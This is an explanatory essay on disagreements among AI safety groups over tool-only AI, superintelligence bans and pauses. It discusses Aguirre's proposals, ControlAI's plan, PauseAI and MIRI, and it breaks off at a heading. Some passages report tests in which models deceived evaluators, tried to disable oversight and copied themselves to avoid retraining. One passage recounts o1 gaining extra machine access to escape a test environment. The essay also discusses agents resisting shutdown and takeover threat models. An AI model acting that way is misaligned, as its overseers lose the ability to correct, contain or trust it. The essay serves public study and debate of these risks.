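# Should AI be kept to tools? Disagreements within the AI safety community

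## What a tool-only future means and how it became a dispute

A tool-only restriction would let companies build AI that people direct and control, but forbid autonomous, general systems that match or exceed human ability. Supporters fear that such systems could escape human control and cause human extinction. Many people who share this fear still oppose the restriction. Some would rather halt all training of stronger general models. Others, many of them at the companies that train those models, doubt that anyone can define such a ban, enforce it, or even campaign for it without doing harm.

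### The vocabulary

An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. An agent asked to arrange a trip searches, compares options, fills in the forms and pays. A passive system supplies information and leaves the user to act on it. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) treats the difference as a spectrum, where a system is more autonomous the less outside input or oversight it has while it acts. Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. His essay proposes a tool-only policy in detail.

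*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of it. Neither term has an agreed threshold. Aguirre objects that there is no single "human level", because people differ enormously and AI is far ahead of them at some skills but behind at others. He uses "full" AGI to mean a system that can do roughly every human intellectual task, unaided, at or above the level of the top experts, which no individual person can do. He defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses the combined expertise of humanity.

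Other campaigners use a different threshold. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for over two decades, uses similar words in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Aguirre would use the term full AGI for a machine slightly better than the best human at everything. Whether that machine also counts as superintelligence in the statement's sense depends on how much better "significantly" means.

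*Tool AI* is the loosest of these terms. It means AI built to do what people direct it to do and to stay under their control, but writers disagree about what makes a system a tool. Some point to narrowness, some to a lack of autonomy, and some to proof that people can control it. Aguirre combines all three. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, a powerful question-answering system can be general but passive, and a modest personal assistant may be general and autonomous but weak. Each can be a tool if its engineers make it as controllable as its power requires. When a system acts by itself, he wants a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. He does not claim that tools are safe, and he compares them to a chainsaw and the combination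 he warns against to a pet tiger.

### What each policy would forbid

People often confuse three proposals. A *tool-only restriction* permits tool AI but forbids autonomous general systems at or above human level. A *superintelligence ban* prohibits developing superintelligence but may leave weaker agents legal. A *pause* halts the training of more capable general models until stated conditions are met.

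| Case | Tool-only restriction | Superintelligence ban | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protein-structure model | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| A 2026 coding agent that works alone for a day | Disputed | Legal, except perhaps for work on AI itself | Legal, but no stronger successor |
| Training a stronger general model | Legal up to a limit | Legal unless superintelligence might result | Forbidden |
| A superintelligence | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden while the pause lasts |

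The protein model, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, is an easy case. It predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of chemical units and does nothing else, and Aguirre gives it as an example of narrow AI. But he would put an expert virology system under closer scrutiny, however narrow and passive it was.

A company might give the coding agent an assignment in the morning and leave it to plan, write, run and repair software unsupervised until the next day. Whether a tool-only restriction allows this depends on what makes something a tool. If tools must lack autonomy, the agent is forbidden. If they must be narrow, the answer depends on whether a regulator looks at the job, which is programming, or at the underlying model, which could draft a contract just as easily. If they must be controllable, the answer depends on the developer's evidence. Aguirre counts "advanced coding assistants"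 as tool AI, along with agents that are competent but narrow and controllable. He would also impose strict liability on systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, so the developer would pay for harm even without proof of fault, unless it could make a convincing safety case. Under these rules, the agent would probably stay legal but become a serious financial risk to its developer.

A ban on superintelligence alone would still allow the coding agent, because being excellent at software is far from outperforming everyone at nearly everything. Some bans add other rules. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the staff of ControlAI, a campaign group that started in Britain, includes a rule against AIs improving other AIs. A critic complained that the rule would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to help. The plan's defenders replied that it covers only systems that developers find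 through mathematical optimisation, not code that humans write. Today's coding agents run on neural networks, which come from that kind of optimisation, so the rule could plausibly keep the agent out of AI research and still let it write payroll software.

Of the three policies, only a pause forbids all training of stronger general models, however harmless the developer expects them to be. Aguirre would license some of these training runs, subject to a hard cap of 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) on the computation that goes into any model's output. In March 2025 he estimated that leading models took about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the cap left room for larger runs. The cap is meant mainly to prevent superintelligence. Aguirre also wants to prohibit full AGI, but he thinks a compute cap is too imprecise to rule it out, so he relies on liability and licensing for that.

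The effect of a superintelligence ban on the same training run is harder to predict. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, interprets the 2025 statement as ruling out any action with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence. He adds that the statement's loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts the ban would barely affect developers in that time. This argument is less persuasive to people who expect superintelligence sooner. For someone who thinks the next large run might produce it, a ban on superintelligence would be nearly the same in practice as a pause.

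### From a design proposal to a demand for law

The idea of tool AI began as engineering advice. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (May 2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The institute wanted to work out how to give a vastly superhuman agent goals that would be good for humanity. Karnofsky thought that even a carefully checked design of this kind had more than a 90% chance of ending in disaster, because its makers would be relying entirely on a complicated theory they had never been able to test.

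His example of an alternative was Google Maps, which considers possible routes, scores them and displays the best one. The user can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky generalised this into two sets of instructions, both of which begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed body of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool presents it to a person in a readable form, along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. He argued that as long as programmers can separate the calculating from the executing, they can leave the executing out. Such a program would contain no instruction to maximise anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive its user.

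Karnofsky was describing a tool-*AGI*. He accepted general and enormously intelligent tools and objected only to a machine that acts on its own conclusions, whereas some campaigners now want tools to be narrow. If people were tempted to build agents anyway to get ahead of competitors, he wrote, the right response was security measures to stop them launching unsafe ones. This is close to what the campaigners now ask of governments, although he was not proposing a law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's co-founder, disputed the distinction between tools and agents in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, as did the essayist Gwern later in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

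For a decade this stayed a dispute among specialists. Then ChatGPT appeared, and on 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000 of them, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. This was a pause in the strict sense, but a limited one. The signatories did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and they wanted researchers to spend the time making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to understand. Developers largely ignored the request.

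Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that drew wide support. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no policy, so signing it committed nobody to a particular remedy. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the field's most eminent scientists, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head three of the leading frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories.

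The next statement did name a remedy, a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute published it on 22 October 2025, the launch date in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement says the prohibition should stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, Nobel laureates and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, but no chief executive of a US frontier developer. The statement had a little over 800 signatures at launch, and the institute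 has since counted 134,015.

Read strictly, the statement asked only for a ban on superintelligence. Tools appear only in the preamble, which says "innovative AI tools" could bring health and prosperity, and in the publicity, where Hardin presents controllable tools for medicine, energy and education as the alternative to slowing AI down. Few people read the statement so narrowly. Axios called the ban a pause in its headline, *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence*, and reported that 64% of Americans in the institute's poll wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI. Hardin gives the same figure for a different opinion, that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. According to Mowshowitz, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. Russell, who had signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium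 in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures.

### The people who disagree

The *tool campaigners*, mainly the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, want to ban AGI or superintelligence and build controllable AI instead. They work mostly by persuading politicians. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes that individual countries first pass their own laws against superintelligence and then build pressure for a treaty.

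The *pause groups* demand a halt first and put the question of which AI to build second. PauseAI and PauseAI US campaign publicly for a halt, and MIRI has drafted the text of an international agreement.

The *lab-based sceptics* work at frontier developers or broadly sympathise with those who do. They accept that the danger is real but doubt that a ban or a one-sided halt would reduce it. In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds this position in a report Anthropic published in June 2026. The report says it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, but rejects pausing alone, arguing that less careful competitors would catch up.

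These groupings are for convenience, and individuals often cross between them. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, prefers to count two camps. The institute itself ran the pause letter before it took up the superintelligence ban. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, signed the 2025 statement although he would have worded it differently. Mowshowitz signed it too, having refused to sign the pause letter. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, signed the statement, and in July 2026 published a plan with five co-authors that fits none of the groups well. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as an attempt to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, with more openness from the laboratories and power shared among more companies and countries. Bengio, the statement's first listed signatory, explained his signature by describing what would be needed "to safely advance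 toward superintelligence", which suggests that he does not want it banned forever.

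## The case for building tools and banning superintelligence

Campaigners for tool AI argue that nobody can now control an autonomous general AI system that outperforms people, so whoever builds one will lose power to it instead of gaining power over rivals. They also argue that tools that stay under control can provide most of what people want from AI. They conclude that governments can ban the dangerous systems without giving up much.

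Aguirre gives the fullest version of the case in *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025). He wrote it in his own name, but says on its website that his opinions are compatible with the Future of Life Institute's official position.

### Why the campaigners expect control to fail

Aguirre worries about the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence because people have some way to manage a system that lacks one of them. A top chess program makes moves that no human could predict, but it only plays chess. A general model has no such limit. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and it acquired abilities that its trainers neither planned nor predicted. Unexpected abilities are tolerable while a model only answers questions, because a person decides what to do with each answer, or while the model is weak enough for people to catch its mistakes. A system that is autonomous, general and highly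 capable removes all of these checks.

Developers could do without the checks if they knew how to give such a system the right motives. Aguirre says they have no method for this, even in theory. Training rewards a model for what it says and does, and a model can learn what people value without valuing it, much as a psychopath can know the rules of decent behaviour and follow them only when it benefits him. Aguirre adds an older argument from AI safety research, that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. This applies whether the agent's job is to make money or to reduce pollution.

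By early 2025 he could point to tests in which models deceived their evaluators, tried to disable oversight or copied themselves elsewhere to avoid retraining. Testers often design situations that invite such behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use, but they do show that current training does not rule it out.

AI companies hope that each generation of models will help align the next. Aguirre compares this to a fern that charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each step might seem to work, but General Motors would still not do what the fern wants.

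Even a perfectly obedient machine might escape control in practice. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre imagines a human chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company lives through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. As Jack Clark (2025) retells it in *Import AI 435*, well-meaning staff find ways around a boss who is hardly ever available, until the company more or less runs itself. Clark called the analogy "quite persuasive", although he co-founded Anthropic, whose work Aguirre wants to restrict.

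Aguirre also appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, from control theory. It says, roughly, that a controller needs as many possible responses as the thing it controls has ways to vary. By this argument, a person trying to control a superintelligence would have far too few. The law is less decisive than this suggests, because a controller only has to manage the outcomes it cares about. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking every molecule of air, and someone who wanted only a working off-switch might need very few responses. But a superintelligence, unlike the air in a room, could plan ways to disable its controls. Aguirre says only that the impossibility "approaches a mathematical fact", and he hopes that engineers might one day use different methods to build a general system with safety properties they can prove.

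*Control Inversion* defines meaningful human control as five abilities: to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Alignment is about whether a system has the right goals, so a superintelligence could be aligned even if people had none of these abilities. Aguirre recommends no policy in the paper, and a reader can accept its conclusion but reject his proposed ban. He also argues that even modestly superhuman systems would have several ways to improve themselves, so AGI could become superintelligence much faster than people commonly assume. If he is right, a law that forbids only superintelligence leaves very little room for error, which strengthens his case for starting the ban at full AGI.

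### Why nobody would win the race

Companies and governments are racing because they expect intelligence to bring them power. Aguirre thinks AI tools do bring them power, but that this becomes less true as systems gain autonomy. He describes a military commander whose AI adviser is faster and better informed than any human staff, and whose advice is consistently good. A commander who ignores it may lose to an enemy who follows their own AI's advice. Eventually the commander does little except click "yes, go ahead", and the AI is making the decisions even though nobody has seized control.

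He sees four ways for such a race to end. The racers might stop, by agreement or because someone forces them to. One might win and prevent the others from continuing. They might destroy each other's capacity to race. Or several might reach superintelligence at about the same time. Winning requires stopping everyone else as well as arriving first, and nuclear-armed rivals who see this coming have strong reasons to sabotage training runs, attack chip factories or go further. This part of the argument does not depend on AI being uncontrollable, because rivals would feel threatened by the leader's system whether they thought it was out of control or obedient, though in different ways. They would act only if they noticed the breakthrough in time and believed it would be decisive.

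In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, applied the same reasoning to a strategy proposed by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Amodei had suggested that a coalition of democracies take the lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chains, scaling up quickly and limiting its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would then have military superiority and benefits to share with countries that joined it. Tegmark objected that this strategy only makes sense if the democracies can control what they build. He used "hopium" to mean the hope that somebody will solve the control problem in time.

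Tegmark distinguishes two races that people often conflate. One is a race for economic and military advantage using controllable AI, which a country can win. The other is a race to AGI, which he argues would end with machines in control no matter which country finished first. An American government that lost control of its own AGI would lose control of America, and the Chinese Communist Party has just as little interest in creating something that could overthrow it. He therefore expects each government to restrain its own companies out of self-interest, as it does with medicines and aircraft. The two governments would then share a reason to press other countries to do the same.

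Some arithmetic shows how much this depends on the first premise. Let *p* be a government's chance of keeping control of what it builds, *W* the value of winning and *L* the loss if control fails. If its rival has already stopped, continuing to race is worthwhile only when *pW* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. A government that thinks the loss would be nine times the value of winning needs more than a 90% chance of keeping control. Two governments that are pessimistic about control would therefore have no reason to break a mutual halt.

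If a rival is still racing, a country that stops alone is not protected from the machine its rival builds, and any real chance of control makes it tempting to get there first. Tegmark's argument is therefore better at explaining why an agreement would last than how to reach one. Aguirre cites the end of the Cold War as a precedent. He says the superpowers realised that a nuclear winter would ruin even an attacker whose victim never fired back, and large arms reductions followed.

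### What tools could deliver

The campaigners' third premise separates them from people who simply want to stop AI development. In *Engineering the future*, the essay's ninth chapter, Aguirre claims that tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants". He says better nuclear physics does not require an AI nuclear physicist, because human physicists would do more with better instruments, as would biologists and chemists. He adds that many of the most impressive scientific systems are already narrow, and that people have barely begun to exploit the general models they have.

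Besides narrow systems, he would build very capable models that answer questions but take no action, general systems at human level, and composites that join several AI components to ordinary software. No single component of a composite would come close to AGI, but the whole would be both general and highly capable, and people could monitor how the parts work together. This is one of his weaker ideas, since harmless parts could together form exactly the combination he wants to forbid, so the guarantee of control has to cover the whole system.

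Aguirre looks to formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as always allowing a human to shut it down. In 2025, engineers could do this for short programs and simple properties. Aguirre expected AI proof software to extend the method to the programs that surround an AI model, and perhaps to the models themselves. He wants the US government to pay for much of this work through an "Apollo project" for secure and trustworthy systems, which would also develop security mechanisms for AI chips and rewrite existing software so that its security can be proved.

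Aguirre acknowledges that some cures would arrive later, which he calls "a real cost". But he argues that if humanity waits until it can build AGI safely, almost everyone still gets the benefits eventually, whereas a mistake made in haste could be permanent. The exceptions are people who die during the delay from diseases that are cured later. Whether the delay seems justified depends on how many such people there would be and how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk of disaster at one in a thousand could accept every other step of the argument and still think the ban would do more harm than good.

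Tools would cause harm of their own. Aguirre expects them to help criminals who could never have assembled a team of chemists, to impersonate people convincingly, and to hold viewers' attention with material made to be compulsive for each individual. He also expects tools to displace a great many workers over a period of years, which he thinks will probably require some form of universal income or assets. On whether humanity can manage all this, his answer is "a clear...maybe", provided that tools stay comparable in power to the best systems of early 2025, when he was writing. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger.

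### Liability, access and outside guardrails

A ban on superintelligence would do little to govern the powerful general systems just below it. Aguirre wants courts to deal with those systems at first, because regulation is slow. The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. He proposes strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, modeled on the law for explosives and other hazardous cargo. Executives would also face personal criminal liability in some cases.

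A developer could qualify for a *safe harbour*, where ordinary fault-based liability applies, by showing that its system lacks one of the three properties or that the property is manageable. A self-driving car company would qualify because its cars only drive. Aguirre hopes that most developers would redesign their products to qualify, and that none would build full AGI until they could make it trustworthy. Lawsuits are a weak safeguard against extinction because nobody would be left to sue, and even a smaller catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay. Aguirre also wants judges to be able to halt dangerous work before it does damage, in case liability is not enough. He relies mainly on hard caps on computation to prevent superintelligence itself.

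The Future of Life Institute (2025) proposed tiers of regulation based on these three properties in a briefing for the AI Action Summit that February. A system weak in all three would face no requirements, and the requirements would grow as more of the properties became strong. The institute presents this as normal practice in other industries, where nuclear reactors and sandwiches are held to different safety standards.

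In May 2026 Aguirre returned to these ideas in the essay series *A Better Path for AI*. It builds on the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles from a meeting in New Orleans that January. According to the announcement, *The biggest AI companies are racing to replace humans* (2026), the declaration left open what human control requires technically, how liability should attach to AI systems and what could prevent a race. The essays' answers include an "autonomy-responsibility framework" and several levels of assurance that a system is safe.

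The new essays also object to more of what AI companies do. The notes to the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* list four races that Aguirre wants to end, in which companies compete to capture people's attention, win their emotional attachment, automate their work and build superintelligence. He now calls for limits on access and guardrails outside the AI system, as well as liability. In 2025 he had already worried that once a company releases a powerful model for anyone to modify, users can remove its safety training. Limits on access fit that worry, as do external guardrails, which don't depend on the model's training.

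The broader list makes the programme relevant to more people, including parents who worry about chatbot companions but have never thought about superintelligence. It also lets people support much of the programme without believing the first premise.

### A Narrow Path, phase by phase

The title of ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, refers to the course humanity would have to take to survive, not to narrow AI. The path is narrow because most other courses end badly. *A Narrow Path* supports eventually building general and very powerful AI, provided that people can control it.

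Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, described the phases in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. Phase 0, on safety, aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Governments would ban superintelligence itself, along with three things that could defeat every other safeguard.

They would forbid AIs from improving other AIs. Miotti's example of a clear violation is GPT-4 helping substantially to develop GPT-5. A researcher could still use AI to transcribe a meeting, and Nvidia could use it to design chips. He would leave the cases in between to the courts. He admitted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up their engineers, so the rule would have restricted normal practice even then.

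Governments would also forbid AIs that can break out of their environment. Miotti's example is a test in which OpenAI's o1 model was given a computer security puzzle that, because of a fault, could not be solved as intended. By his account, the model gained extra access to the machine running the test, started a new environment and solved the puzzle there. It never left the server, but it got past one of its boundaries. A developer that found this ability in a model would have to remove or contain the ability, or give up the model.

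The third prohibition covers *unbounded* AIs, whose abilities their developers cannot predict. An engineer can calculate how much traffic a bridge will bear before anyone builds it, and the maker of a program that looks for cancer in scans can be similarly confident that it will never hack a computer. Makers of general models, by contrast, often keep discovering new abilities for a year after release. Miotti would not ban all general models, but he would ask developers to show that their models lack particular dangerous abilities. For example, a developer could leave all chemistry out of the training data so that the model cannot help with chemical weapons. This standard is demanding because a general model may learn some chemistry from other material, and the developer would have to show that it had not.

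Phase 1 aims for stability. No country will keep such rules for long if others ignore them, so the plan calls for an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes. The agency would monitor large computing facilities and check that every country licenses its developers properly. The plan would also restrict the spread of the most powerful models. Miotti argues that this would protect privacy in the long run, because once dangerous AI is in every home, only mass surveillance could make the world safe again. Aguirre describes the plan as more centralised than his own, because it sends all frontier development through a single international body and prohibits outright what he would restrict by degrees. He endorses it, but thinks it needs even more political will than his.

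In Phase 2, called flourishing, humanity would build *transformative AI*, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy and science, as a tool under human control. First it would need a science of intelligence. Researchers can predict that a model with ten times the computation will be better, Miotti says, but not at what point it will be able to persuade people or write code at a human level. He compares this to the study of heat before thermometers. The authors hope that AI built this way could help end disease and extreme poverty. Only a science of intelligence could settle whether AI can be that powerful and still fall short of superintelligence.

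### Where the campaigners disagree

Although the campaigners share slogans, they disagree about today's agents. In early 2025 Aguirre described most general AI as tool-like, partly because it was not yet competent enough to be trusted with complicated actions. He accepts agents that are narrow and controllable, and is alarmed only by autonomous AI experts that can do almost anything. Miotti draws the line earlier, and thinks of agents that act in the world as something close to a foreign adversary. He says that if companies were only building chatbots, there would be some things to worry about, but not on this scale. Under his Phase 0 rules, an agent that escaped its test environment would be illegal until its developer fixed the problem, even if it was useful and fell far short of superintelligence.

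They also disagree about what to tell people first. ControlAI leads with extinction. Miotti says the purpose of Phase 0 is to "stop dying", and the introduction to *A Narrow Path* begins with the possibility that humanity will end. The Future of Life Institute has moved towards a positive vision of AI that serves people rather than replacing them. In its opening paragraph, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* warns of a "race to replace" people as carers, companions and workers, and goes on to childhood, family and faith.

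The two groups differ partly on tactics and partly on what they want to prevent. Miotti expects most labour to be automated even if nobody builds superintelligence, and he offers this as reassurance that a ban would not stop progress. Aguirre considers the wholesale replacement of workers one of the main reasons not to build AGI. Both would ban superintelligence, but if obedient machines did nearly all the work, that would be a success under ControlAI's plan and close to a failure under Aguirre's.

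## The case for pausing first

Pause groups agree with the tool campaigners that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but they would not begin by asking governments to choose between good and bad AI.

PauseAI's *Core Positions* argues for pausing soon because PauseAI expects AGI or superintelligence within a decade and thinks researchers will very probably not have solved alignment by then. If both forecasts are right, AGI or superintelligence will arrive before anyone can make it safe, and useful tools will help only if they speed up safety work. MIRI's staff share this view. Their paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls a halt "the only acceptable mitigation" for misalignment and AI takeover.

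PauseAI also argues against waiting until the danger is closer. Its *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?* uses Stuart Russell's rule that someone who faces an uncertain deadline should act as if the earliest plausible date were the real one. Protest, lobbying and treaty negotiations could take years, and meanwhile investors will put more money into AI and into lobbying against a pause. PauseAI accepts that if the early date turns out to be wrong, a premature pause would deprive people of some benefits, but it considers the near-term risk high enough to justify that.

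### What PauseAI would forbid and what it would allow

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold to do it. PauseAI wants a treaty enforced by an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with no fixed end date rather than the letter's minimum of six months.

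In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) proposed three limits on training and would stop a run that exceeded any of them. A model could not have more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns in training), take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or have abilities that its developer expected to exceed GPT-4's. Developers could exceed these limits only with a guarantee of safety. An agency would also review much smaller training runs, perhaps those for models with a billion parameters or more, and would approve a model for release only after testers had found no dangerous capabilities.

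The computation limit is one-hundredth of Aguirre's proposed cap, and would have stopped developers roughly where they were in early 2025. PauseAI (2025) replaced the comparison to GPT-4 with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. GPT-4 had scored about 86%, so the limit hardly changed. In the April version from PauseAI (2026), a large enough coalition of countries could also veto the release of even a safe superhuman system, for instance because they objected to the values its makers had given it.

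Under PauseAI's proposal, image recognition for diagnosing cancer and the classifiers in self-driving cars would stay legal. PauseAI expects almost all such models to be too small to reach its limits. But it has deliberately not defined "narrow" AI, because models often get better at a narrow job by learning general things, as ChatGPT's did. It gives the hypothetical example of an image generator capable enough to draw pictures of working code. Read literally, the limits would require a guarantee of safety for any model large enough to cross one, whatever its purpose.

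The rule on releases might restrict today's coding agents more than the rule on training would. PauseAI names writing code as a dangerous capability, along with manipulating people and planning strategically, and a company could hardly show that its coding agent can't write code.

Pause groups therefore permit tools but do not make building them part of their proposals. In the charter it adopted in March, PauseAI (2026) says it is not against technology and does not want AI development to stop permanently. MIRI expects narrow AI to keep helping with biology and medicine during a long moratorium. Neither group proposes anything like Aguirre's programme of public investment in tools. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, would pause first and worry about the benefits later.

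Stopping large training runs may not stop progress. Tan points out that when PauseAI began, developers were improving models mainly by training bigger ones, but more of the gains now come from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. A developer could obey the training limits and still get better results from an existing model. Chips could also keep improving during a pause. If the computation that a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, it will be 16 times greater after a ten-year pause and 256 times greater after twenty. Ending the pause suddenly could then bring a dangerous jump in ability.

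In response, PauseAI proposes pausing the relevant improvements in chips, algorithms and how models are run too, though it admits that software is harder to trace than hardware. It also suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training methods. These additions make the policy more robust, but they go well beyond a halt to training and would affect chip designers and academics who have never trained a large model.

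### Elmore's argument for a simple demand

Elmore defended the simpler version in reply to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. The post's writer had taken a course on AI safety and concluded that humanity should not build AGI until it was confident that doing so was a good idea. The writer liked Aguirre's tool proposal but thought a pause was neither feasible nor quite warranted yet, and suggested that governments instead agree in advance on the warning signs that would trigger one.

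Elmore welcomed the post but rejected the delay. She argued that "Pause AI now" is the clearest message available, and that people can rally around it while still disagreeing about how a pause should work. She considers it less realistic to campaign for a pause at exactly the right moment, because everyone would first have to agree on when that is. People who use the slogan are also claiming that the danger is already too high. If they are right, governments should pause AI development first and settle the technical details afterwards. She added that advocates who call a moratorium unrealistic help make it so, because what is politically realistic depends partly on what the public asks for.

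The slogan leaves out who should pause. If the United States stopped alone, its rivals would catch up, and American developers would then have less time to spend on safety when the systems became really dangerous. A pause that achieved nothing might also make people less willing to consider another. Elmore replied that she wants an international pause. She personally thinks even a pause in one country would be better than none, because foreign developers imitate American research and would progress more slowly without it. That may be true, but the gap would still close unless the pause slowed foreign developers more than it slowed the Americans.

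PauseAI's proposals have been ambiguous about whether one country should pause before others. In both the 2024 and 2025 versions, PauseAI begins by saying that individual countries should act "right now", then explains why no country can be expected to pause for long unless others do. By mid-2026 the wording was stricter. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, describe the demand as a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause".

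### Whether a pause or a tool-only rule is the clearer line

A pause may be easier to keep to than a lasting tool-only rule because it stops developers further from dangerous capabilities. If a company trains a model slightly beyond the limit, it has plainly broken the rule, and the model is probably still well short of superintelligence. Under a tool-only rule, developers can come much closer to AGI if they leave out whatever would turn a tool into an agent. Developers may add autonomy and users may hand over decisions so gradually that nobody can say when the system stopped being a tool. Some frontier developers' safety policies have the same weakness, since the developers promise to stop only when tests reveal particular abilities. The tests then have to be very accurate because there is little room left to correct a mistake.

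The main counter-argument is that a tool-only rule might be needed only until the tools have helped researchers make agents safe. In that case, a fairly small group of leading developers would have to hold back for a while, which is much easier to arrange than getting everyone to hold back forever. A full pause can be temporary too, and its supporters expect it to end once safety theory, and the experiments that the theory supports, justify going on. But it would probably last longer than a tool-only rule, because researchers would have to do the same safety work without stronger tools.

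This gives the tool-only rule an advantage if tools can solve the alignment of superhuman agents, but nobody has shown that a system could do so while remaining narrow or passive enough to count as a tool. If the system needed broad knowledge and had to run long experiments by itself, the developer would have to break the rule to do the research needed to end it. PauseAI leaves less room for this kind of research. Its proposed agency could approve some larger training runs if their safety were assured, so that researchers could learn from the results.

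### MIRI's four trajectories

MIRI calls for a halt after ruling out the alternatives. In the *Summary* of a research paper from May 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team compares four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. The team judges each by whether it would avoid loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and dictatorship or bad values becoming permanent.

Under a *light-touch* approach, governments leave most decisions to the companies, much as they did in April 2026. MIRI says this does nothing to address loss of control. Companies might also release very capable models openly, which would help terrorists make biological weapons, which are easier to make than to defend against.

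In a *US national project*, the American government would race to superintelligence, perhaps through something like the Manhattan Project, and try to keep the results inside its borders. It would be rushing to build a system it could not steer, and other countries would have reasons to sabotage the project or go to war over it. MIRI agrees with Tegmark that winning would not help, because the machines would end up with the power.

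Under the *threat of sabotage*, countries would deter one another by threatening cyberattacks or worse against any project that went too far. They would have to notice each dangerous project in time, and the threats could lead to war. A country that had given up on military advantage might still build a dangerous system to make money.

MIRI prefers the fourth option, *off switch and halt*. Countries would first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development everywhere. They would monitor advanced chips, restrict the publication of methods that reduce the need for those chips, and steer key researchers towards safer work. After an alarming incident, or without waiting for one, they could use the switch for a short pause and then arrange a long moratorium. MIRI wants the halt, but recommends starting with the switch if a halt is not yet politically feasible. Building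 the switch could take years, and a government could begin without believing it would ever need to use it. Anthropic's 2026 report supports having the option to slow or pause, which comes close to endorsing this first step.

The comparison depends heavily on two of MIRI's assumptions. The first is that human extinction is the likely default result of superintelligence, so any path that leads there fails almost automatically. Someone who thought alignment was probably solvable would give the national project more credit. The second is that the world could follow each path, since the four harms only describe what would happen if it did. If one major power secretly broke a halt, the result might be the race or the sabotage that MIRI wants to avoid. MIRI argues for starting early because the danger of permanent dictatorship is worse if the halt comes after one country has gained a decisive lead.

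### Mass movement or briefings

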